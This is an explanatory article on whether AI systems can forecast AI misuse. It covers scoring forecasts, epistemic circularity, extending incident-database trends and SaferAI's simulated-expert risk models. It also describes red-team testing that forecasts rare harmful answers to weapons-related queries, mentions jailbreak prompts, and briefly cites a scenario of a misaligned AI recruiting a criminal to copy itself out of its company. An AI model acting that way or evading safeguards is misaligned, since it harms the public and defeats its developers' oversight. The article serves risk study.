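# Should AI systems forecast the misuse of AI systems?

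## What does it mean for AI systems to forecast the misuse of AI systems?

Forecasting AI misuse means estimating how often or how soon people will use AI systems to do harm, or how much damage they will cause. People who need such estimates increasingly ask an AI system for them. Suppose that in December 2026 an analyst at an insurance company asks a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, how likely it is that losses from AI-assisted ransomware will double next year. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The model retrieves a few dozen news items, writes a page of reasoning and puts the probability at 30%. The analyst must then decide how much of the insurer's money to stake on that estimate.

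The FBI says attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods.

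No one can judge the 30% until someone settles what would double. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts ransomware losses for 2025 at more than $32 million, based on over 3,600 complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. The bureau calls that figure artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages and outside repair work, and some victims give no amount. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the FBI also reported on AI-related crime for the first time, linking more than 22,000 complaints to nearly $893 million in losses. Those cases included investment scams, impersonation and tech support fraud, and the ransomware total is separate. The FBI did not track the AI category in 2024, according to PPC Land, so there is no earlier year to compare.

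Surveys of victims give far higher shares. In a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security firm Semperis, 84% of the ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covers another survey, in which two-thirds of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. Victims see the ransom note and the damage, but they usually have to guess which tools the attackers used.

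The choice of definition can determine the forecast. If the AI-assisted share of ransomware losses is 84%, AI-assisted losses can double only if total ransomware losses grow by at least 68%, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Using 84% here is generous, since Semperis counted victims, not dollars. If the true share is 20%, AI-assisted losses can double without any growth in the total, by rising to 40% of it.

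### Misuse, and how forecasting differs from detection and testing

Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as fraud or hacking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adds the condition that the harm goes against the developer's wishes, and separates misuse from other risks by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and in a mistake, it causes harm without knowing that the developer would object. Structural risks are harms that arise between many people and systems, with no single one at fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, which Inside Privacy summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The condition about the developer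 matters little to an insurer, because a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does the same damage whatever the developer wanted. The categories can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company.

During misuse, the AI system may be working exactly as its user intends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misuse as amplification. It expresses an attacker's effective capability as a function of what the attacker could do alone and what the AI can do, with the result depending on the attacker's expertise, the task, the available tools and the restrictions on use. The gain is usually called uplift. A forecaster of ransomware losses therefore has to predict people at least as much as software, including how many gangs there are, how skilled they are, and how well hospitals and town halls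 maintain their backups.

Forecasting is easily confused with detection and capability testing. Detection looks for harm that is happening or has happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe it as identifying and analysing signals that an incident may have occurred, including sorting false alarms from real ones. Capability testing gives a model a set of tasks to find out what it can do. In the insurer's case, a capability test might establish that a model can write working file-locking code, and a detector might flag an account that requested such code this morning. Neither result is an estimate of what gangs will take next year. Jackson and colleagues stress that capability tests do not measure risk, because harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how the target defends itself. Sidhu and colleagues expect better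 detection to give forecasters better records to work from. They also find that incident forecasting, routine in aviation and epidemiology, has barely begun for AI.

### Two kinds of forecaster

A pretrained forecasting model takes a series of numbers and predicts the ones that come next. Its developers train it on a very large collection of series, such as electricity demand, shop sales and road traffic, by withholding the later part of each series and adjusting the model until its output comes close to the withheld values. The model learns common patterns this way, such as trends, yearly cycles, sudden steps and the slow decline after a spike. It can then extend a new series, such as sixty months of reported ransomware losses, without further training, usually with a range of values for each coming month. If the model can also generate whole continuations, an analyst can draw a thousand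 of them and count those in which next year's total is more than twice this year's. If there are 120, the forecast probability that losses will more than double is 12%. The forecast depends only on the numbers, not on what they measure, so if police arrested the leaders of the largest ransomware gang last week, it would stay the same until the arrests affected the reported losses.

An LLM analyst reads text and outputs a probability. Its developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and reason in steps. When asked whether ransomware losses will double this year, the model typically writes out how often yearly losses have doubled in the past (the base rate), adjusts that figure for this year's circumstances, and states a probability. The model generates this probability as text, like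 the rest of its answer, and no fixed formula ties it to the reasoning before it. The same question asked twice may return 25% and then 35%, so users often run the model several times and take the median. Some risk modellers have tried replacing human specialists with simulated experts, which are LLM analysts whose prompts assign them a profession.

The choice between a pretrained forecasting model and an LLM analyst often depends on how much data there is. The FBI's category for AI-related crime has only one annual figure, and a pretrained forecasting model can't make a useful forecast from one point. For the newest kinds of misuse, the LLM analyst is more or less the only option of the two.

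### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of questions. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose the insurer's model answered three questions, with these invented results:

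| Question about next year | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the FBI count more AI-related complaints than this year? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will reported ransomware losses double? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will ransomware close a large hospital network for a week? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, which gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Most of the error comes from the hospital question, where the model gave the wrong outcome the higher probability.

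Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. In the example, the forecasts average 57% and only one event in three occurred, so the forecasts may be too high, though three questions are far too few to tell. A forecaster who answered one-third to every question would match the overall frequency exactly but score worse, at 0.22, for failing to separate the likelier event from the others. Good forecasting requires this ability, called discrimination, as well as calibration.

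The Brier score, where lower is better, can mislead when events are rare. If a certain kind of attack occurs in 2% of months, a forecaster who always says 2% scores 0.0196 on average, and one who always says 0% scores 0.0200. The second forecaster does almost as well despite ruling the attack out, so a forecaster can have an excellent average score and still completely miss the misuse that matters most.

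The insurer's 30% is also hard to check. Next year will produce only one outcome, and neither a doubling nor its absence could show that 30% was wrong. The analyst can only rely on the model's record on other questions, and has to ask where that record came from and whether it carries over to this one.

### Where the circularity lies

The model that produced the 30% is the same kind of technology as the tools that ransomware gangs use. This raises a worry that consists of four claims, any one of which can be true without the others.

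One claim is that the forecaster learned from the same data as the systems whose misuse it forecasts. Jackson and colleagues note that the composition of the training data heavily influences an LLM's estimates, and they cite experiments in which language models favoured well-documented contexts. Sharing data isn't necessarily a defect, since human analysts also read the same reports as each other. It can even help. A gang that asks a chatbot for ideas will get roughly the ideas that a similar chatbot would list in a forecast, so an attack that both models miss may never take place. The danger is attacks that people think of themselves and then carry out with the model's help. The claim mostly doesn't apply to pretrained forecasting models, because they learned from series of numbers rather than the text that trained the chatbots.

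A forecaster may also fail to think of uses that the systems it monitors make possible. Sidhu and colleagues list the early signs of novel failures as an open problem for forecasting. For example, if a new model lets one criminal negotiate with ten thousand small businesses at once, an older model may give a sensible probability for earlier kinds of ransomware attack but no probability for this one. Human forecasters can miss such uses too, but they can try out a new system on the day it appears. An LLM analyst depends on its users or its search tool for information about anything after its training data ends.

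Forecasting misuse differs from forecasting the weather because misusers can react to the forecast. A gang can put the insurer's question to the same public model, see which targets it rates as unlikely, and attack those. It can also publish misleading text where the model's search will find it. Both would be possible even if the forecaster shared no data with any other AI system.

Developers reuse much of their training data from one model generation to the next, and later models also train on published forecasts. If the 2026 model underrates some kind of attack, its successor may repeat the error, and their agreement would look like evidence that the forecast was right.

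Jackson and colleagues named this family of concerns "epistemic circularity" after a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk, cybersecurity and governance. They applied the term to simulated experts, because the tools that estimate the risk derive from the same architectures as the systems being assessed. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and better at recognising an evaluation, and they consider it worst where there are few real events to check against. They did not rule out simulated experts. Human experts who know both AI and the field of attack are scarce and expensive, and although some participants distrusted the substitute, there was strong interest in testing it. Jackson and colleagues call for rigorous validation and for combining automated estimates with human oversight.

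### Harmless and harmful circularity

The term comes from philosophy. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious method is to compile a track record by checking many perceptual beliefs and reporting what share were true (say, 97%). But checking whether there is a goldfinch outside the window means looking, or reading an instrument, which also requires looking. One must therefore already trust perception to accept the argument's premises, although the argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not among those premises. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise sound argument for its reliability must draw on that source.

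Alston held that if a person can have justified beliefs from perception without first proving perception reliable, then the argument's premises can be justified and can justify its conclusion. But the argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts perception. Alston later conceded that this achieves little. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, one can also say of a crystal ball that, if it is reliable, its record will show that it is. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), Alston's position remained divided.

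Other philosophers see a deeper fault. The encyclopedia describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such readings she declares the gauge reliable, though she has never checked the tank. The point most relevant to the insurer is Michael Bergmann's, that anyone with a real reason to doubt a source cannot remove the doubt with beliefs that come from the same source. The four claims above are reasons of that kind. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* allows for a benign kind of circularity, in which one examines a witness's long testimony critically instead of accepting the witness's word for their own honesty. An analyst can examine a model's forecasts in the same way. If the model gives 30% to a doubling of losses and 20% to a rise of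 at least half, its forecasts are inconsistent, because every doubling is also a rise of at least half. Such tests can expose a bad forecaster, but passing them proves little, since consistent forecasts may still be wrong.

A language model also differs from perception in that it is not a basic source, so an analyst can check its reliability without relying on it. Insurers' payouts and police records exist whether or not anyone consults the model, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes it did not produce avoids the circularity. People must still use their eyes to read those records, but the remaining circularity is harmless because nobody in the dispute doubts perception. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) states the general rule that the data behind a model must stay distinct from the observations used to evaluate it. An insurer could easily break this rule by accident. If it has a language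 model read claim files and label attacks "AI-assisted", and then scores the same model's forecasts against those labels, it repeats Roxanne's procedure of checking a source against itself.

Asking a second model for its opinion is a weaker check. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when one language model's output serves as evidence for another's, a claim is being treated as an observation, and that using a stronger second model does not fix this. The argument is right when the second opinion adds nothing new, but it goes too far if the second model has examined bank records that the first never saw, or if the two models make mistakes on different questions. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If they always err together, they always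 agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as one model alone. *Epi-Logic* (2026) similarly concludes that groups of models monitoring other systems help where their blind spots differ, but do not remove a bias that all the models share. How strongly real models' errors correlate has to be measured.

Checking forecasts against outcomes also has limits. Ordinary ransomware and fraud provide outcomes to check every year, even if they are badly counted. The catastrophic attacks that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened, and waiting for them to validate a forecast would defeat its purpose. Another limit follows from Alston's definition of a reliable source as one that tends to yield truths in the situations in which it normally functions. A good record on ransomware in 2025 and 2026 supports trust in forecasts about similar attacks, but it is much weaker evidence once a new model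 makes another sort of attack possible or gangs begin to plan around the forecast.

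## What can past incidents and small tests say about future misuse?

The simplest way to forecast misuse is to count past cases and extend the trend. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did, through misuse or by accident. Human editors review each submission. The database's yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger automated monitor that searches the world's news. A narrower website, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists only cyberattacks where someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

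### Extending the AI Incident Database to 2030

A January 2026 project that began at a forecasting hackathon predicted how many incidents the AI Incident Database will record each year until 2030. It used ordinary statistics, so its predictions are also a benchmark that an AI forecaster ought to beat.

The project's main tool was Poisson regression. This method treats each year's count as a random draw around an expected number, and lets the expected number grow by a constant percentage each year. Because the counts began to climb steeply around 2021, the project allowed the growth rate to change in that year. A model of this kind can be written as

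$$N_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t), \qquad \log \lambda_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-2021)$$

where $N_t$ is the count in year $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the expected count. The expected count grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ a year before 2021 and $e^{b+c}$ afterwards. Fitting the model means finding the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the recorded counts most probable. The project gave recent years extra weight. It also scaled up the incomplete count for 2025, using the usual pattern of reporting over the months of a year.

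A separate logistic regression divided each year's total among seven types of risk, such as malicious misuse and misinformation. The project then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions and took the range that contained 90% of the results.

The forecast was that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030, with malicious misuse, misinformation and system safety failures growing fastest. Over five years, a sixfold rise means growth of 43% a year and an elevenfold rise means 62%, so a modest difference in the growth rate nearly doubles the projected number of incidents. The ranking of risk types depends partly on the modellers' choice to put more emphasis on types that had recently surged.

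The project tested its method by predicting the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier years and comparing the results with a baseline that extended the recent average. The model did not beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents jumped. This is weak support for the method because the test covered only three years. The project also used the errors in those years to set the width of its ranges, so the same years can't show whether the ranges are right. In addition, a forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had trouble knowing that growth had just changed permanently.

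The newest figures fit the projection. The annual count of incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. Atherton's roundups report 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for the following three months, and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The entry numbers imply another 109 for February to April. That makes 466 in twelve months, against 362 in calendar 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are seven months apart, so the count is growing by about 54% a year. The comparison is rough, because editors also add old incidents. The main test of the projection is whether such growth can last until 2030, which would take the database to between 2,200 and 4,000 incidents a year. The modellers expect the rate to level off once people have fully adopted AI, but their model doesn't include this levelling off.

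### Smoothing the OECD's monthly counts

Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, made a similar forecast from the OECD's monthly figures for January 2018 to October 2024. They used exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

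Here $y_t$ is the new count, $\ell_t$ is the level and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the level is 500, the new count is 600 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the level moves to 530. Versions of the method for growing series also smooth the month-to-month change in the same way and add it to the level once for each month ahead.

The monthly count of incidents and hazards rose from about 20 in 2018 to over 500 in late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. Cebrian and colleagues offered three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 a month if AI adoption goes unchecked, around 1,000 with moderate growth, or fewer than in 2024 under strong regulation. The monthly counts contain no information about regulation, so linking each scenario to a level of regulation is an assumption. Together, the scenarios allow for nearly any outcome. Cebrian and colleagues also projected that security incidents alone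 could exceed 1,000 a month, as many as the middle scenario has for all incidents. The hackathon project avoided this inconsistency by modelling shares of a total.

Their paper also gives an example of why trends break. Over 1,400 "jailbreak" prompts, which people use to get around a chatbot's safeguards, appeared in online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. In June 2023 an OpenAI update to ChatGPT made such prompts harder to use, and fewer appeared, although a forecast that extended the spring trend would have predicted a rise.

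It is hard to tell which scenario the incident counts fit best. Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326, which looks like the decline in the optimistic scenario, but those figures exclude hazards, the events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the combined number at about 10 a day in one place and 30 a day in another, or about 300 and 900 a month. The higher figure is close to the middle scenario for 2030. The counter on an OECD (2025) page stood at about 17,048 in mid-September 2026, and the total was about 18,100 in early October, an increase of nearly 60 a day. The OECD changed its method of selecting incidents in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier records to match, so some of that increase may be old material, and the series that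 Cebrian and colleagues extended no longer exists in the same form.

### A worked example with AI-assisted hacking

The hacking site covers misuse alone, and its series is short enough to forecast by hand. On 17 November 2026 it listed 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 so far. At the same pace for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be 177 × 365/321, or about 201. Simple rules applied to the first three years would have given very different forecasts:

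| Rule | Forecast for 2026 | Compared with 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last year | 80 | 121 too low |
| Add last year's increase of 53 | 133 | 68 too low |
| Repeat last year's growth (×2.96) | 237 | 36 too high |
| Poisson regression | 284 | 83 too high |
| Log-linear fit | 354 | 153 too high |

A log-linear fit draws the best straight line through the logarithms of the counts. Here the fitted count is 22.1 in 2024 and quadruples each year, so the forecast for 2026 is 22.1 × 16, or 354. The fit gives the five attacks of 2023 as much influence as the eighty of 2025, so three more entries for 2023 would have lowered the forecast from 354 to 259. Poisson regression gives more weight to the larger counts and comes closer. Neither method allows for slowing growth, but growth slowed from a factor of 5.4 to 3.0 and then to about 2.5.

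The ranges matter as much as the central forecasts. If the Poisson model's expected count of 284 were exactly right, 90% of outcomes would fall between about 257 and 312 by chance, and a count of 201 would be very unlikely. But three data points give only a rough estimate of the growth rate, and accounting for that uncertainty widens the range to roughly 190 to 420. An insurer who saw only the narrow range would have been far too confident in it.

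"Repeat last year's growth" came closest here, but picking a rule after seeing the answer gives no evidence that it will come closest again. Which rule did worst depends on the scoring. "Same as last year" missed by fewer attacks than the log-linear fit, but it was wrong by a factor of 2.5, against 1.8. The example is also easier than real forecasting, because it uses the 2023 to 2025 counts as they stood in November 2026. Someone forecasting on New Year's Eve 2025 could not have known about attacks from that year that nobody had yet written up.

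### How a pretrained forecasting model would treat these counts

A pretrained forecasting model would use the monthly counts, since three annual figures provide almost no information. To forecast 2026, it would receive 36 numbers, which average just over three attacks a month and include eight zeros in 2023. Many such models first divide a series by its average, so that electricity demand and shop sales, for example, have a similar scale.

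The hacking series is hard for such a model to forecast. With only three Januaries of data, the model can't tell a yearly cycle from a coincidence. The 2026 counts average about 17 a month, more than five times the average of the input. Demand for electricity or groceries rarely grows like that, so a model trained mainly on steadier series may predict that growth will fade. That tendency would have helped in 2026, when growth slowed, but it would badly underestimate a kind of misuse that kept quadrupling. Bursts in the counts are also a problem. Eight of the 27 attacks listed for 2024 involve groups that used ChatGPT, five dated February and three dated October, the months when OpenAI published reports on malicious users. A model given only the counts can't separate the effect of OpenAI's publishing schedule from a change in crime.

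It is unknown whether these difficulties make pretrained forecasting models unusable for AI misuse. Sidhu and colleagues' 2026 review mentions no test of such a model on counts of AI misuse, and there may be none. The review lists as an open question which forecasting methods from other fields, if any, would suit AI incidents. A fair test would be easy to run. Someone could give the model only the data available on a past date, have it forecast the next twelve months, repeat this for many dates, and compare its errors with those of the rules in the table. Until someone does this, an insurer has no reason to prefer such a model to a trend line drawn by hand.

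### The counts measure reports

All these methods forecast the number of entries in a database, and that number can change when the amount of misuse does not. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks every year. If investigators publish 40 of them one year and 60 the next, recorded attacks grow by 50%. If investigators published the same share every year, the count would still be too low, but the growth rate would be correct.

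The people who run the hacking site say their counts show "what got noticed and written up", which leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Of the site's 289 entries, 201 rest on a single independent publisher and only 57 on two or more. They grade 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases for 2024, 13 of the 80 for 2025 and 79 of the 177 for 2026. That shift probably reflects real attacks, but security firms also have more reason to investigate and publicise autonomous attacks than another AI-written phishing email.

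Reporting delays distort the most recent part of a series, which forecasters care about most. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI's count. Late additions could explain the gap, and Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps revising past years. Epidemiologists handle the same problem in disease reports with "nowcasting", which estimates the present from incomplete data. If editors usually record 60% of a month's incidents within three months, and they have recorded 30 by then, the true total is probably about 50. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) proposed building such measures for AI incidents. The hackathon project's adjustment for 2025 was a simple form of nowcasting. It works only if the delay stays about the same from year to year, but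 Atherton, who edits the roundups, writes that the delay varies considerably.

A few people also have a large influence on the record. According to the hackathon project, one person compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so the trend may change with that person's interests or available time. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led the editor to look through earlier local coverage, and the May to July batch ended up with at least fifteen incidents from that small country. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The clusters also violate Poisson regression's assumption that incidents arrive independently. Searching in this way makes the time series less reliable, even though it improves the record, which Stanford HAI finds leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

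What counts as one incident also varies. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD requires actual harm for an incident, and that nobody has settled when repeated failures count as one. One OECD entry, *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), reports the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks rose 89%, so it covers a great many attacks. By contrast, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has three overlapping entries dated 3 October 2026 for one wave of attacks on South Korean financial firms. It also lists a speech by SoftBank's chief executive about the dangers of AI as a hazard.

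Part of the increase in recorded incidents comes from increased news coverage of AI. The monitor's developers found that incidents had increased in number but stayed stable as a proportion of all AI-related events in the news, according to *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), and the OECD's site now describes that proportion as falling. Harm could still be growing, because more people use AI every year, which would increase both harm and coverage. But anyone who extends the raw count is partly forecasting how much journalists will write about AI. Forecasts for each type of misuse have the same weakness. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain attention over time while others come and go or fade.

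### Language models already write part of the record

AI systems help produce the OECD's incident counts, so an insurer cannot treat those counts as outcomes recorded independently of AI. Since November 2024, the OECD has used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to filter out news events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o to classify each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the summary, assigns the type and severity of harm, and checks whether two reports describe the same event. Before November 2024, the OECD used older machine-learning methods.

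People select the incidents in the AI Incident Database, but researchers at MIT use a language model to sort them by type of risk. The hackathon project took its risk types from MIT, so its forecast that misuse will grow especially fast probably rests on a model's labels. The classification tool gets some incidents wrong, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers and finds that the best models agree with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other. But the comparison covered only ten incidents, and the experts' agreement on the severity of harm was just 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative and to check them by other means.

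This is a practical form of the circularity that Jackson and colleagues described. If GPT-4o tends not to label some new kind of fraud as an AI incident, that fraud will be missing from both the series a forecaster learns from and the outcomes used to score the forecaster. A more common but less dramatic problem may be that the count can jump or drop on the day the labelling model changes. Labelling a sample of news events by hand, using the same rules every year, would reveal both problems.

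### Extrapolating from a small test to millions of users

Past incident counts are weak evidence of what people will do with an unreleased model. Its developer can test it before release, but a test may use a thousand queries, while the public may send billions. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, the test will almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such risks from the small test.

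A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when someone asks it once. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.001. An ordinary test tries the query only once, so the model would almost certainly refuse and pass. Measuring the probability shows how close the model came to failing, and most of the risk comes from the queries with the highest probabilities.

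Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out very small probabilities. They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, it implies that the far end of many distributions follows one of three shapes. For the shape that Jones and colleagues assume, called Gumbel, the share of queries $S$ that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

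$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set $S$ to $1/n$ to find the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

To illustrate the extrapolation with invented figures, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that every further tenfold increase will do the same. One query in 10,000 should then reach about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%. From a thousand queries with no visible failure, evaluators could therefore predict a query that succeeds about once in sixty attempts.

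Jones and colleagues compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from its tail. The many ordinary queries largely determine the curve's shape, so its estimates can be wrong for the few extreme queries that matter.

The researchers tested both methods on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From small samples of these queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value (between 0.1% and 10% if the true value was 1%).

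The forecasts were less accurate across all sample sizes combined, with 72% falling within an order of magnitude of the true value and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of those misses must involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The baseline did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. This difference is important in a safety test because an underestimate can lead the developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

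Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in different words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and checked them for useful content. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

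The method can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer among all $n$ queries:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the overall risk could be high even though no single query was likely to work.

The main limitation is that the simulated users did not adapt. They sent queries from a fixed distribution, and the test queries came from the same distribution. A real criminal who gets a refusal rewords the request, splits it into harmless-looking parts or copies a trick from a forum. The straight line describes what happens when more people try the same sorts of thing, and it doesn't account for someone who tries something new. The test is also somewhat circular, because one version of Claude wrote the queries that tested other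 versions, so the forecast covers the requests that Claude tends to produce. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion means a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far, but they could not check it.

Like other capability tests, this one does not give an insurer expected losses, and the incident counts are too crude to estimate them. The method is more immediately useful to developers. Jones and colleagues suggest running it continuously on real queries after release, so that the sample includes users who adapt and the forecast changes as they do. That would cover only models that the developer hosts, not those that people download and run themselves.

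## Can language models stand in for human risk experts?

Incident counts and capability tests can't provide estimates of losses, so risk modellers split an attack into steps, estimate how much AI would help at each one, and calculate the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models from the research organisation SaferAI. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them. For the other eight, SaferAI used simulated experts, all copies of the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

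Jackson and colleagues had this practice in mind when they warned of epistemic circularity. The circularity is unusually direct here because SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a set of hacking puzzles to help define the state of the art. Claude was therefore estimating how much a system about as capable as itself would help criminals.

### From attack steps to expected harm

Each risk model combines one kind of attacker, target and attack. The attackers range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a leading state's spies who steal missile designs. The scenario closest to the insurer's question involves a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. They break into small companies through a flaw in a public web application, copy the files, encrypt them and demand a ransom. The expected harm per year is

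$$H = A \times N \times \prod_{i} p_i \times D$$

where $A$ is the number of such gangs, $N$ is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after completing the step before, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines. An attack fails if any step in the model fails. Within a step, two techniques may each be enough. If they work independently with chances of 50% and 40%, at least one works 70% of the time.

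SaferAI first estimates every quantity as if attackers got no useful help from AI. These baselines come from police and industry reports and from past cases, and an outside specialist reviews each risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a test of this review. SaferAI replaced three of twelve probabilities with false ones and warned the reviewer that it might have done so. The reviewer objected to all three, but mildly. For example, SaferAI had raised the estimated chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer called "a little high". Since the reviewer objected so mildly to a 20-point error, a 5-point error would probably go unnoticed.

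To estimate uplift, SaferAI first measures AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. An expert answers questions such as how often a gang would gain administrator rights with an AI system that can reliably solve a given puzzle but none harder. Repeating these questions for harder puzzles links benchmark performance to each quantity in the formula. BountyBench's tasks are not ranked by difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank them and a specialist check some of them. Even the risk model that human experts completed therefore relies partly on AI judgement.

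Each expert gives a range for every quantity. To combine these estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible annual losses. Each set of values comes from a single expert so that one expert's optimism about defences isn't combined with another's pessimism about attackers.

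### The human panel and its simulated copy

The method began with a smaller pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Its two human panels estimated only the chance that attackers with access to an AI system would succeed in developing malware.

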